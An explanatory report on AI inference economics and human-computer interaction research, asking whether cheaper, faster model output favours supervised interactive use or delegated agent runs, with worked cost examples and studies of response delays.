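# Does cheap, fast AI inference favour interactive tools or autonomous agents?

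## What separates interactive use of AI from delegated use?

In interactive use, a person stays present and steers or checks the model after each short stretch of work. In delegated use, the person hands over a whole task, leaves, and reviews the result. Programmers do both, often with the same model on the same day, and most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions AI systems took through its public programming interface. Programming also suits delegation because anyone can run code to see whether it works, whereas a legal opinion is harder to check.

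The price and speed of a model's output affect whether interactive or delegated use makes sense, but which one cheap, fast output favours is less obvious than it seems.

### Tokens and waiting

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 450-word page is roughly 600 tokens. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and providers commonly charge for it by the token. Many models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI bills that reasoning as output, so a short reply can cost much more than its visible text alone would.

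Latency is the time a user waits for a response. The chipmaker NVIDIA writes it as a sum:

latency = time to first token + generation time

The time to first token is the delay before anything appears. It covers the trip across the network, any queue at the provider and the model's processing of the prompt, according to the IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards. Generation time depends on output speed, the number of tokens per second that reach one user. (Definitions differ slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* divides the tokens by the whole duration of the request, initial delay included.)

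At 60 tokens per second, a 600-token answer takes ten seconds to write. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives a speed of 1,000 tokens per second for a model built for real-time coding. At that speed, the same answer takes 0.6 seconds. A one-second delay before the first token raises the waits to 11 seconds and 1.6 seconds. Most of the wait for the fast model is then the initial delay, which faster output doesn't shorten.

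### Agents, harnesses and turns

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and shows its work to the user.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software that runs the loop, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead.

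A turn is everything an agent does from receiving a human message until it stops. It may be a one-sentence answer with no tool calls or a day's work. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

### One bug, handled four ways

Suppose an online shop has a bug: the checkout page charges sales tax on the full price of discounted goods.

With code completion, the programmer finds the faulty line without the tool's help and starts to retype it. The tool proposes the rest, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. The model writes perhaps ten tokens between one human judgement and the next.

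In a chat exchange, the programmer pastes in the whole function, describes the symptom and gets back an explanation with twenty corrected lines. The programmer reads them, copies them into the project and runs the tests. If a test fails, the programmer pastes the error message back into the chat. The programmer is carrying results between the computer and the model by hand, which a harness does automatically.

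The programmer only has to give an attended agent the complaint. The agent searches the project, opens some files, edits two of them and runs the tests while the programmer watches the log. Depending on the settings, the harness may pause for permission before each command. If the agent starts to rewrite the entire tax module, the programmer interrupts. This sort of watching is common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% reported that they watch the output and step in when needed. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction.

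For an overnight run, the programmer gives the agent a bug report in the evening and goes home. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes telling an agent running on the model Claude Fable 5 not to stop until he woke up. He found that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. This is a customer story on the seller's own website, so it shows that such runs are possible but is not evidence that they are typical. A programmer who delegates this way also doesn't see the changes until morning. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, reports that more autonomy can make the result more correct but leave the developer with a poorer understanding of it.

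These four differ in how much work the AI does between human checks. That is a matter of degree, so no sharp line divides them. The attended agent and the overnight agent, for example, may be the same program with different settings.

Engineers have graded degrees of autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Completion and chat make the programmer an operator, who directs everything. An attended agent can make the same programmer a collaborator, who shares the work, a consultant, who gives feedback on request, or an approver, who only signs off on consequential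 steps and clears obstacles. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. A programmer who is asleep at home while the agent works is somewhere between approver and observer. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, uses six levels, and the upper ones also take into account how many agents run at once. He adds that a good day's engineering involves several levels.

The levels are less clear in use than on paper. Pilot participants found the five roles slow and difficult to interpret, so Wu and colleagues switched to a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Answers for every kind of activity ranged from 1 to 5. Even for testing, which developers delegated most freely, 12% kept close supervision. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, differences between activities explained only 2.1%, and neither explained the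 rest. Because people doing the same job choose differently, there is no fixed list of interactive and delegable tasks, and price and speed could influence the choice.

### Three measures of autonomy

People who call one agent "more autonomous" than another may have any of three measurements in mind, and these often disagree.

One way to distinguish interactive from delegated use is by the length of a turn. Anthropic measures how long the model in its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical turn lasts under a minute. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy, and the flaw is serious when studying the effects of speed. If a model starts to write twice as fast, turns get shorter even if people delegate as much work as before. Someone who measured only turn length would wrongly conclude that use had become more interactive.

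Another measure is the share of decisions that the person makes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). In the checkout example, the programmer decides that tax should apply to the discounted price, and the agent decides where in the code to apply it. The measure depends on a model's reading of transcripts, which is a weakness, but faster hardware does not distort it as it does turn length.

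The last difference is whether the person must approve actions before they happen. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable oversight, distinguishes software that forces the agent to stop, say before every terminal command, from instructions that let the model decide when to ask. Only the forced stop guarantees that the person is asked, and even then they may not read the permission prompt. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, a difference too small to mean much given the sample size.

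Users can supervise an AI without approving each step. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They were watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

Turn length, human approval and who makes the decisions can give different results for the same session. One programmer writes a three-page specification, turns approvals off and lets the agent run for two hours. The turn is long and has no approvals, but the human made most of the planning decisions. Another types one vague sentence and then clicks "yes" forty times, approving every action but making almost none of the decisions. A very fast model might complete the whole tax fix in fifteen seconds without approvals, which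 would count as chat by turn length but as delegation by any other standard.

There is some disagreement about who sets an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability: a highly capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. Anthropic holds that autonomy emerges from the model, the user and the product together. The two views are reasonably compatible if the designer sets the limits and the user chooses within them. On either view, autonomy does not simply follow from capability. If it did, price and speed would have little effect on whether people use AI interactively or delegate to it.

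### Two rival hypotheses

The case for interactive use starts with latency. Suppose a job takes twenty rounds of asking and checking. If the model needs thirty seconds per round, the person waits ten minutes in total, long enough to be tempted to hand the job over and do something else. If it needs one second, the total wait is twenty seconds, and the person can easily stay involved. OpenAI designed Codex-Spark with this in mind, letting users interrupt and redirect the model as it works. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, aim for responses within five seconds so that programmers who work for Cognition's customers stay focused, though they admit that the threshold is arbitrary.

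One argument for delegated use is that lower prices make longer runs and routine retries affordable. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the same budget pays for a run ten times as long, or for ten attempts at the same bug. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would produce at least one good fix in three tries with a probability of 7/8. Attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and someone or something still has to pick out the good fix.

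Lower latency makes it easier for a person to stay involved, but it also helps delegated use by making the person the slowest part of the process. If the person spends one minute reading each answer in the same twenty rounds, the job takes twenty minutes and twenty seconds with the fast model, and reading accounts for twenty minutes of that. A still faster model would save at most twenty seconds. To finish sooner, the person has to check less often or let the agent run unattended. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that letting the agent run unattended also frees the developer for other tasks.

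Both could be right about different parts of a job. OpenAI expects the two modes to blend, so that a person has quick exchanges with one model while other agents work on longer tasks in the background.

Safety researchers care whether cheap, fast inference favours interactive or delegated use because a person who checks each step can stop a damaging action before it happens, rather than discovering it when they read the result. If delegated use also turns out to be cheaper, competition may push people to give up these checks even where they would rather keep them. This worry is central to an older debate over whether AI systems should be tools or agents.

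Growth in agent use does not by itself show that cheap, fast inference favours agents, because models have also become more capable. Alberti's overnight run is an example. He recalls that before Fable 5 an agent could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour", and he credits the change to the model's ability to keep track of what it is doing, without mentioning price or speed. Anthropic does have a reason to think capability is not the only cause, because its longest turns grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, without a jump at each new model. But the users and the product also changed over those months.

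A launch that seems to be about speed can also change other things that affect how people use a tool. Codex-Spark is a smaller model than the standard GPT‑5.3‑Codex, and by default it makes minimal edits and does not run tests unless the user asks. If programmers supervise it more closely, that might be because it is quick, because it is weaker, or because it does less per request. A cleaner comparison would use the same model at different speeds. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that would allow this, since it generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version of the same model.

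## Can AI output be cheap and fast at the same time?

Anthropic sells its model Claude Opus 5.5 at two speeds and charges twice as much per token for the faster one. Speed costs more mainly because the same hardware can generate text quickly for a few users or slowly for many. When it serves only a few, they have to cover the whole cost of running it.

### Why a fast token costs more

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, and the chip can work on all of the prompt's tokens at the same time because they already exist. The model then writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. At each step, the chip has to fetch the active weights (the numbers learned in training that the model needs for the current token) from memory. Fetching them usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

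An example shows how much this matters. Its round numbers are invented, but they are roughly those of a current data-centre chip. Suppose a machine can read 10,000 gigabytes per second from memory and perform 5 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. It has 300 gigabytes of memory and rents for $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second. The model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, which fill 100 gigabytes. For each token, it uses every weight in two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

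When the machine writes an answer for a single user, it needs 10 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The machine processes prompts far more efficiently because it can read the weights once for all the tokens in the prompt. It processes a 10,000-token prompt in about 0.4 seconds but takes 100 seconds to write a 10,000-token answer.

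Providers put the idle arithmetic to work by serving many users in one batch. At each step the machine reads the weights once and computes the next token for everyone. It also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, which users can't share. If that record takes up one gigabyte per user, the figures come out like this:

| Users in the batch | Time per step | Output speed per user | Throughput | Cost per million tokens |
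|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s | $10.10 |
| 10 | 11 ms | 91 tokens/s | 909 tokens/s | $1.10 |
| 100 | 20 ms | 50 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s | $0.20 |
| 200 | 30 ms | 33 tokens/s | 6,667 tokens/s | $0.15 |

Serving 100 users at once instead of one halves each user's speed but makes tokens 50 times cheaper. At 200 users, the memory is full. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner compares serving users together to a painter rotating among eight apartments while the coats dry. The painter finishes all eight in about 14 hours instead of 24, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long.

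The whole curve follows from the time per step. With *b* users, the machine reads 100 + *b* gigabytes per step, so each user gets an output speed of

*s* = 10,000 / (100 + *b*)

Throughput is *b* × *s*. Solving the first equation for *b* and substituting gives

throughput = 10,000 − 100*s*

Every extra token per second for each user therefore reduces the machine's total output by 100 tokens per second. At the assumed rent, a million tokens cost 10 / (100 − *s*) dollars. The price rises steeply as *s* approaches 100, the speed at which the machine spends all its time reading weights for a single person. Doubling the speed from 40 to 80 tokens per second triples the price, and doubling it from 49 to 98 multiplies the price by about 25.

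A provider can get past that ceiling by splitting the model across several machines, each of which reads only its share. With ten machines and 100 users, the reading time falls from 20 milliseconds to 2. If the machines could exchange their partial results instantly, every user would get ten times the speed at the same cost per token. If the exchange adds 3 milliseconds per step, each user gets 200 tokens per second and a million tokens cost $0.50, which is four times the speed for 2.5 times the price. Going from ten machines to a hundred would raise the speed by only another 56%, because the 3 milliseconds don't shrink, and would raise the price more than sixfold.

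*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, does this calculation more fully. It accounts for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delay, and searches over batch sizes and ways of splitting the language model to find the fastest output at each cost per token. The result for each language model is a frontier, a curve along which more speed always costs more per token. MLPerf Inference, a public benchmark of serving hardware that reached version 6.1 in September 2026, allows for the same trade-off by having separate tests with and without latency limits, since a machine can reach very high throughput if its responses are allowed to be slow.

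### What moves the whole curve

Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time the large model's weights are read. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one step, much as it would process a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. kube-dojo's *Inference Economics*, a history of serving methods, credits the technique to teams at Google and DeepMind in 2022 and 2023. It helps most when batches are small. On the invented machine, checking five tokens for each of ten users takes 2 milliseconds of arithmetic during an 11-millisecond step, so the check adds almost no time. For 200 users, the arithmetic takes 40 milliseconds, longer than the 30 milliseconds the step would otherwise take, so it becomes the bottleneck.

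Reducing the number of active weights also helps at both ends of the curve. If the example model had half as many, a batch of 100 would run a third faster and cost a quarter less. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In a big batch, this saves less than the number of active weights suggests, because different users' tokens need different experts and the machine reads most of them anyway.

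The easiest way to get speed is to use a smaller model, which is partly why OpenAI's Codex-Spark is fast. Smaller models are usually less accurate. Epoch AI compared models from the major providers and found that, among those with the best combinations of accuracy and speed, halving the error rate typically makes a model two to six times slower.

Cerebras and Groq change the hardware instead. Their chips keep the weights in memory on the chip, next to the arithmetic units, where reading is many times faster. This memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had shown a 70-billion-weight model running on Cerebras hardware at 2,000 tokens per second as early as October 2024. Much larger and more capable models now run on such chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed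 of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT‑5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. According to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the speed comes without any loss of quality. If so, the fast version isolates the effect of speed, which Codex-Spark does not.

Fast output does not require special chips, however. Two months later OpenAI offered an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which keep most of a model's weights in separate memory. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a chipmaker's account of its own product, Harris (2026) reports up to eight times the standard speed. Harris adds that OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that serves them. Better models can therefore make output faster, so speed and capability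 are not independent.

Diffusion language models start from a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes, rather than writing one token at a time. If a 256-token block needs 32 passes, each reading of the weights yields eight tokens on average. Like speculative decoding, this takes extra arithmetic per token, which makes it less attractive for large batches.

The provider can choose how to use the gain from any of these methods. If the invented machine could read memory twice as fast for the same rent, 100 users would each get 100 tokens per second at half the old price per token. But a batch of 200 would still cost less per token than a batch of 100.

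### The price of doubling the speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the same model at several speeds, which makes their price lists a good source on what speed costs when capability stays fixed. These are the prices for a million output tokens in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*:

| Tier | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | $20 | $10 |
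| Standard | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Fast | $80 | $80 | $40 |
| Ultrafast | $120 ($240 from March 2027) | – | – |

Batch customers send in a large set of requests and collect the results later. They give up control over when the work happens, and neither company states an output speed for it, so nobody can compute a price per doubling of speed between batch and standard. OpenAI also offers discounts for shorter waits, with 30% off background requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight.

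The higher tiers have stated speeds. If a tier multiplies the price by *p* and the speed by *r*, each doubling of speed multiplies the price by *p* raised to the power 1/log₂*r*. Anthropic's fast mode costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed, so each doubling multiplies the price by about 1.7. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the same price and speed multiples for its own fast tier. Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra costs six times the standard price for up to eight times the speed, or about 1.8 per doubling. The step from fast to Ultrafast alone works out at about 1.9 per doubling. Speed gets more expensive as the customer buys more of it, as the worked example predicts, but the price rises far less steeply than on a single machine.

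All of these speeds are maximums, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee any particular latency for fast mode on GPT-6 Astra. If fast mode only doubles the speed when demand is high, the user still pays twice the price.

Prices also reflect what a company wants to sell. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, although the hardware will not change overnight. Anthropic has instead cut its premium for speed. According to Mercer's *Claude Opus 4.8 pricing*, fast mode cost six times the standard rate on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only twice the standard rate on Opus 4.8, while the standard rate stayed at $25. The advertised speed gain was 2.5 times for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the price multiplier for each doubling of speed fell from about 3.9 to about 1.7. In an older Anthropic price list, *Claude Model Pricing*,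 fast output cost twelve times as much as batch output ($150 against $12.50), compared with four times as much on the current models. Anthropic's cut comes closest of the price changes here to isolating the cost of speed, and it makes close supervision cheaper.

OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* recommends Ultrafast for interactive applications and coding, and tells customers not to run large asynchronous jobs in fast mode because such jobs often don't need the speed. This advice supports the natural assumption that people at their screens buy the fast tiers and delegated work goes to the cheap ones.

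But a batch discount is poorly suited to an overnight agent. Each of the agent's calls to the model depends on the result of the previous one, so it can't submit them all together. If an agent makes 100 calls and each waits ten minutes in a queue, the waiting alone takes almost 17 hours. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on the service where it hosts agents for customers. Batch discounts suit large sets of separate requests, such as classifying a million emails. Customers usually pay at least the standard price for a delegated run, which also benefits from speed. Harris points out that faster responses matter most when an agent repeats them across a long sequence of steps.

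### Cheaper tokens, longer jobs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the 13-fold annual rate.

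Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely with the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card, and so can run on a home computer, trail the frontier by a year or less.

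These trends track the price of a fixed level of capability, so they do not show the price paid by a customer who always buys the newest model. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens when OpenAI launched it in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40, a 20% cut.

Agents also use many more tokens than chats do. On Opus 5.5, a chat exchange with a 1,000-token prompt and a 600-token answer costs 1.6 cents. Anthropic's pricing page gives a sample one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, whose tokens cost 50 cents, about 31 times as much. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would take about 16 months for the session's tokens to cost what the chat costs now. The session is a billing example, not a measured average, and long runs can use far more tokens.

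One reason is that the harness sends the model the entire task history with every call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The new material totals only 100,000 tokens, but the model receives about 5 million input tokens over the run. At the full Opus 5.5 input price, that would cost $20.20.

Providers avoid most of this cost by caching the processed history and reusing it. Anthropic charges 25% extra to store new input for five minutes and, on Opus 5.5, 5% of the normal price to reuse it. The input for the same 100 calls then costs about $1.49. The price of reused input has fallen faster than the price of other tokens. On Fable 5.2, reused input costs 2.5% of the normal input price, against 10% on most of Anthropic's older models. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60%, three times its cut for output.

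Cheaper caching helps any long agent run, whether or not somebody is watching, but it puts a small penalty on human pauses. If a programmer spends ten minutes reading an agent's work, the five-minute cache expires. With a 100,000-token history, the next message costs 50 cents to process instead of 2 cents, unless the programmer paid more in advance for a cache that lasts an hour. That is little compared with ten minutes of a programmer's pay, but an unattended agent that keeps working doesn't incur this charge.

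Whether growing token use will cancel out falling prices is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of inference could be a lasting burden, because customers pay it with every use, whereas a company can spread the cost of training over all its users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so quickly. Epoch AI seems to be right about any particular task, since a bug that is expensive for an agent to fix this year should be cheap to fix next year. Total spending can still rise if people keep giving agents harder and longer tasks.

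A more capable model can also shorten a job. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set new benchmark highs at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. The cut in output prices alone would have lowered that cost by only a fifth. Cheaper caching may explain some of the rest, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models get better results with fewer output tokens.

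A low cost per attempt is worth little if the attempt fails. Keverenge also reports early testers' complaints about unproductive loops and abandoned assignments. In one reported case, days of coding improvements left a project performing worse. OpenAI responded that it had made substantial changes in the last days before launch, which some reviewers had probably missed.

Over a longer period, AI output has become both cheaper and faster. Anthropic lists fast output from Claude Opus 5.5 at $40 per million tokens, compared with $75 for standard output from Opus 4, a much older and weaker model. But batch output from Opus 5.5 costs $10, and fast output is likely to remain more expensive than batch output because most improvements that let a provider generate text faster for a few users also let it generate text more cheaply for many.

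## How does waiting for an AI change the way a person works?

A customer who pays double for fast output may save only a few seconds per answer. Psychologists and computer companies have studied such waits since the 1960s. Their results suggest that saving a few seconds can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how long the original wait was.

### The two-second rule

The idea that a computer should reply within two seconds is often traced to IBM. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, set a maximum acceptable delay for nearly all of the 17 kinds of request he considered. He allowed a tenth of a second for a keystroke to register, one second to turn a page, two seconds for a simple look-up and 15 seconds to run a short program. He ran no experiments and called the figures his "best calculated guesses".

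Miller's reasoning was about short-term memory. Someone who looks up a phone number has to remember the name until they find it, and then the digits until they have dialled. A delay in the middle of a step makes them likely to forget, but a delay afterwards does little harm. Miller thought a designer who had just worked out an idea would wait a minute or two for the computer, but would find even a few seconds intolerable in the middle of the idea.

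Miller also expected efficiency to fall in sudden drops as delays grow. Once someone's attention has moved elsewhere, more delay does little further harm, so for some tasks a ten-second wait may be no better than a five-minute one. He advised that software should free the user to do something else if a reply will take more than 15 seconds.

IBM later collected measurements. Doherty and Thadhani (1982), in a brief for business customers, give the number of commands a programmer completed per hour at different response times. The last column follows from the other two:

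| Computer's response time | Commands per hour | Time the person took before the next command |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 180 | 17.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 208 | 15.3 s |
| 1.0 s | 252 | 13.3 s |
| 0.6 s | 279 | 12.3 s |
| 0.3 s | 371 | 9.4 s |

Each command took 10.3 seconds less on the fastest system than on the slowest. Only 2.7 of those seconds came from the computer, and the other 7.6 came from the programmers taking less time. Doherty's explanation was that people plan several actions ahead and have to work out the plan again after a delay. But people may also type different commands on a quick system, such as three small ones instead of a carefully composed one, so commands per hour is a poor measure of work done.

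The brief also gives some evidence on finished work. In one IBM laboratory, engineers wired a circuit card on screen in 66 minutes instead of 82 when the response time fell from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds. At an IBM site in Portsmouth, England, programmers with sub-second responses produced 58% more per month than on a similar project six months earlier, and testers found fewer than half as many faults for the same amount of software. However, those programmers had also been given their own terminals, and IBM sold the larger processors that the brief recommends.

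*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments that slowed search results for some users by 50 to 400 milliseconds for four or six weeks and compared them with a control group. A 100-millisecond delay reduced daily searches per user by 0.2%, and a 400-millisecond delay reduced them by 0.59%. These effects are small, but with the 400-millisecond delay the reduction grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. Those users still searched 0.21% less in the five weeks after Google removed the delay, so they seem to have got into the habit of searching a little less.

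Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, asked 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two large datasets through interactive charts while thinking aloud. For one dataset, the software took an extra half second over each operation, and the researchers did not tell participants about the delay. People worked for about as long with the delay, but they looked at less of the data and made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. Those who had the slow version first also did worse in their later, fast session.

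Adding half a second is a long delay for a chart that normally reacts in 20 milliseconds. The same delay made no clear difference to how often people tried to zoom, which already took a full second. Language models often take ten seconds or more to answer, so these results may not apply to them.

Even with older software, slower interaction sometimes helped people. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne with a sliding-tile puzzle. When people had to type a command for each move instead of pressing a key, they planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. If people treat AI the same way, fast answers should lead them to try small things and see what happens, while slow answers should lead them to write fuller instructions and ask for more at once, which is closer to delegating.

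### When a slower answer seems better

The clearest experiment on delay in AI chat found almost no change in behaviour. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chat assistant that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The same model wrote every answer, and the text always appeared at 25 tokens per second, so the experiment isolates the delay before the first token. Each person did three short writing or advice tasks. Those who waited longer sent about as many prompts, copied about as much text and reported no more frustration.

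People who waited longer also rated the answers slightly higher. On a seven-point scale, thoughtfulness scored 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine, but the rating at twenty seconds did not differ reliably from either. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

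These participants were paid to finish, so they had a reason to sit through the wait, whereas visitors to a public website can just leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site where people put a question to two unnamed models and can vote for the better answer. Hard questions often get slow answers, which makes the effect of waiting difficult to measure, so the study used days when a model was slow for everyone because its provider was congested.

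In 324,029 conversations, slower answers were no more likely to win the vote, but they made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Doubling the wait lowered the share who did by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the longest waits. The share hardly varied among the faster four-fifths of conversations, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, but in the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. Chen and colleagues also found that congestion made users of an ordinary ChatGPT service less likely to send another message.

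An answer can also arrive too quickly. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled its side of the screen in a fraction of a second. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched the model write it and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the replayed text superficial or incorrect more often. People may give credit for effort they can see, or they may read more carefully as text unfolds, and the study doesn't establish which. The fastest models can write a page in under a second, so people might rate their answers lower too.

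Neither study shows that waiting improves answers. Waiting could improve people's own work if they used the time to think, but only five of Tan and colleagues' participants described doing anything useful with it. But Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-presented delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad.

People tolerate delays less when they expect replies at the pace of conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer pauses made virtual characters seem less competent and engaging, and made people less willing to talk to them again. Miller had observed that a silence of more than four seconds between two people becomes embarrassing.

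In code completion, a short pause can help because it keeps the tool from interrupting. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested a tool that at first offered a suggestion after every keystroke. Developers accepted 4.9% of its suggestions at first, 15.4% when it waited 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and 18.6% when it adjusted the pause to their recent behaviour. They also dismissed far fewer suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too soon to have read them.

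Only nine developers tried the three versions, and they did so one after another, so practice may explain some of the gain. The acceptance rate can also rise just because the tool makes fewer unwanted suggestions, even if developers accept no more in total. The model still has to be fast, because the tool waits for the developer to stop typing and the model must then answer before they start again.

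### Leaving and coming back

Coding agents can take minutes, which gives people time to do something else, but they then have to remember where they were. *EditFlow* (2026), a paper on code suggestions, cites an estimate that an interruption rate of 10% can nearly double the time a task takes. If that means one interruption for every ten steps, each interruption adds about as much time as ten uninterrupted steps. The estimate is second-hand, and the effect probably varies a lot with the task, but it suggests why a wait can delay someone's work by more than the length of the wait.

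For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use AI agents every day, and asked about their most recent waits. Eleven had switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most found the logs hard to follow and felt they were wasting time.

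Part of the trouble was that nobody knew how long a run would last. One participant said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". A person who leaves has to keep checking, because the agent may finish or get stuck at any moment. A predictable four-minute wait might be easier to use than one that averages two minutes and varies widely.

The researchers also tried to improve the wait without shortening it. They built a side chat, Sidecar, in which people could ask about the agent's work and plan the next step without interrupting the agent. In a test with 16 people, participants spent less time away from the task and noticed decisions they had left out of their instructions, but they also reported more mental effort. Some of the harm from waiting therefore seems to come from having nothing useful to do, and a better harness could address that without a faster model.

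It is less clear that AI has made programmers switch between tasks more overall. *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports that AI users returned to their programming window slightly more often over the months, while non-users returned less often. When asked, about as many developers thought AI had reduced their switching as thought it had increased it. The study's logs cover AI use in general and don't isolate the effect of its speed.

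*Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a study of how developers experience progress, suggests that having to reorient themselves when an agent returns can break developers' flow, the state of being completely absorbed in a task. But it also holds that a developer who directs several agents may make faster progress despite having less flow.

### The "semi-async valley of death"

Some waits are too long to hold a person's attention but too short for them to start on anything else. Cognition calls this range the "semi-async valley of death". Asynchronous ("async") work runs in the background while the person does something else. *Bridging the semi-async valley of death*, a post by another toolmaker, places the valley between about five seconds and several minutes.

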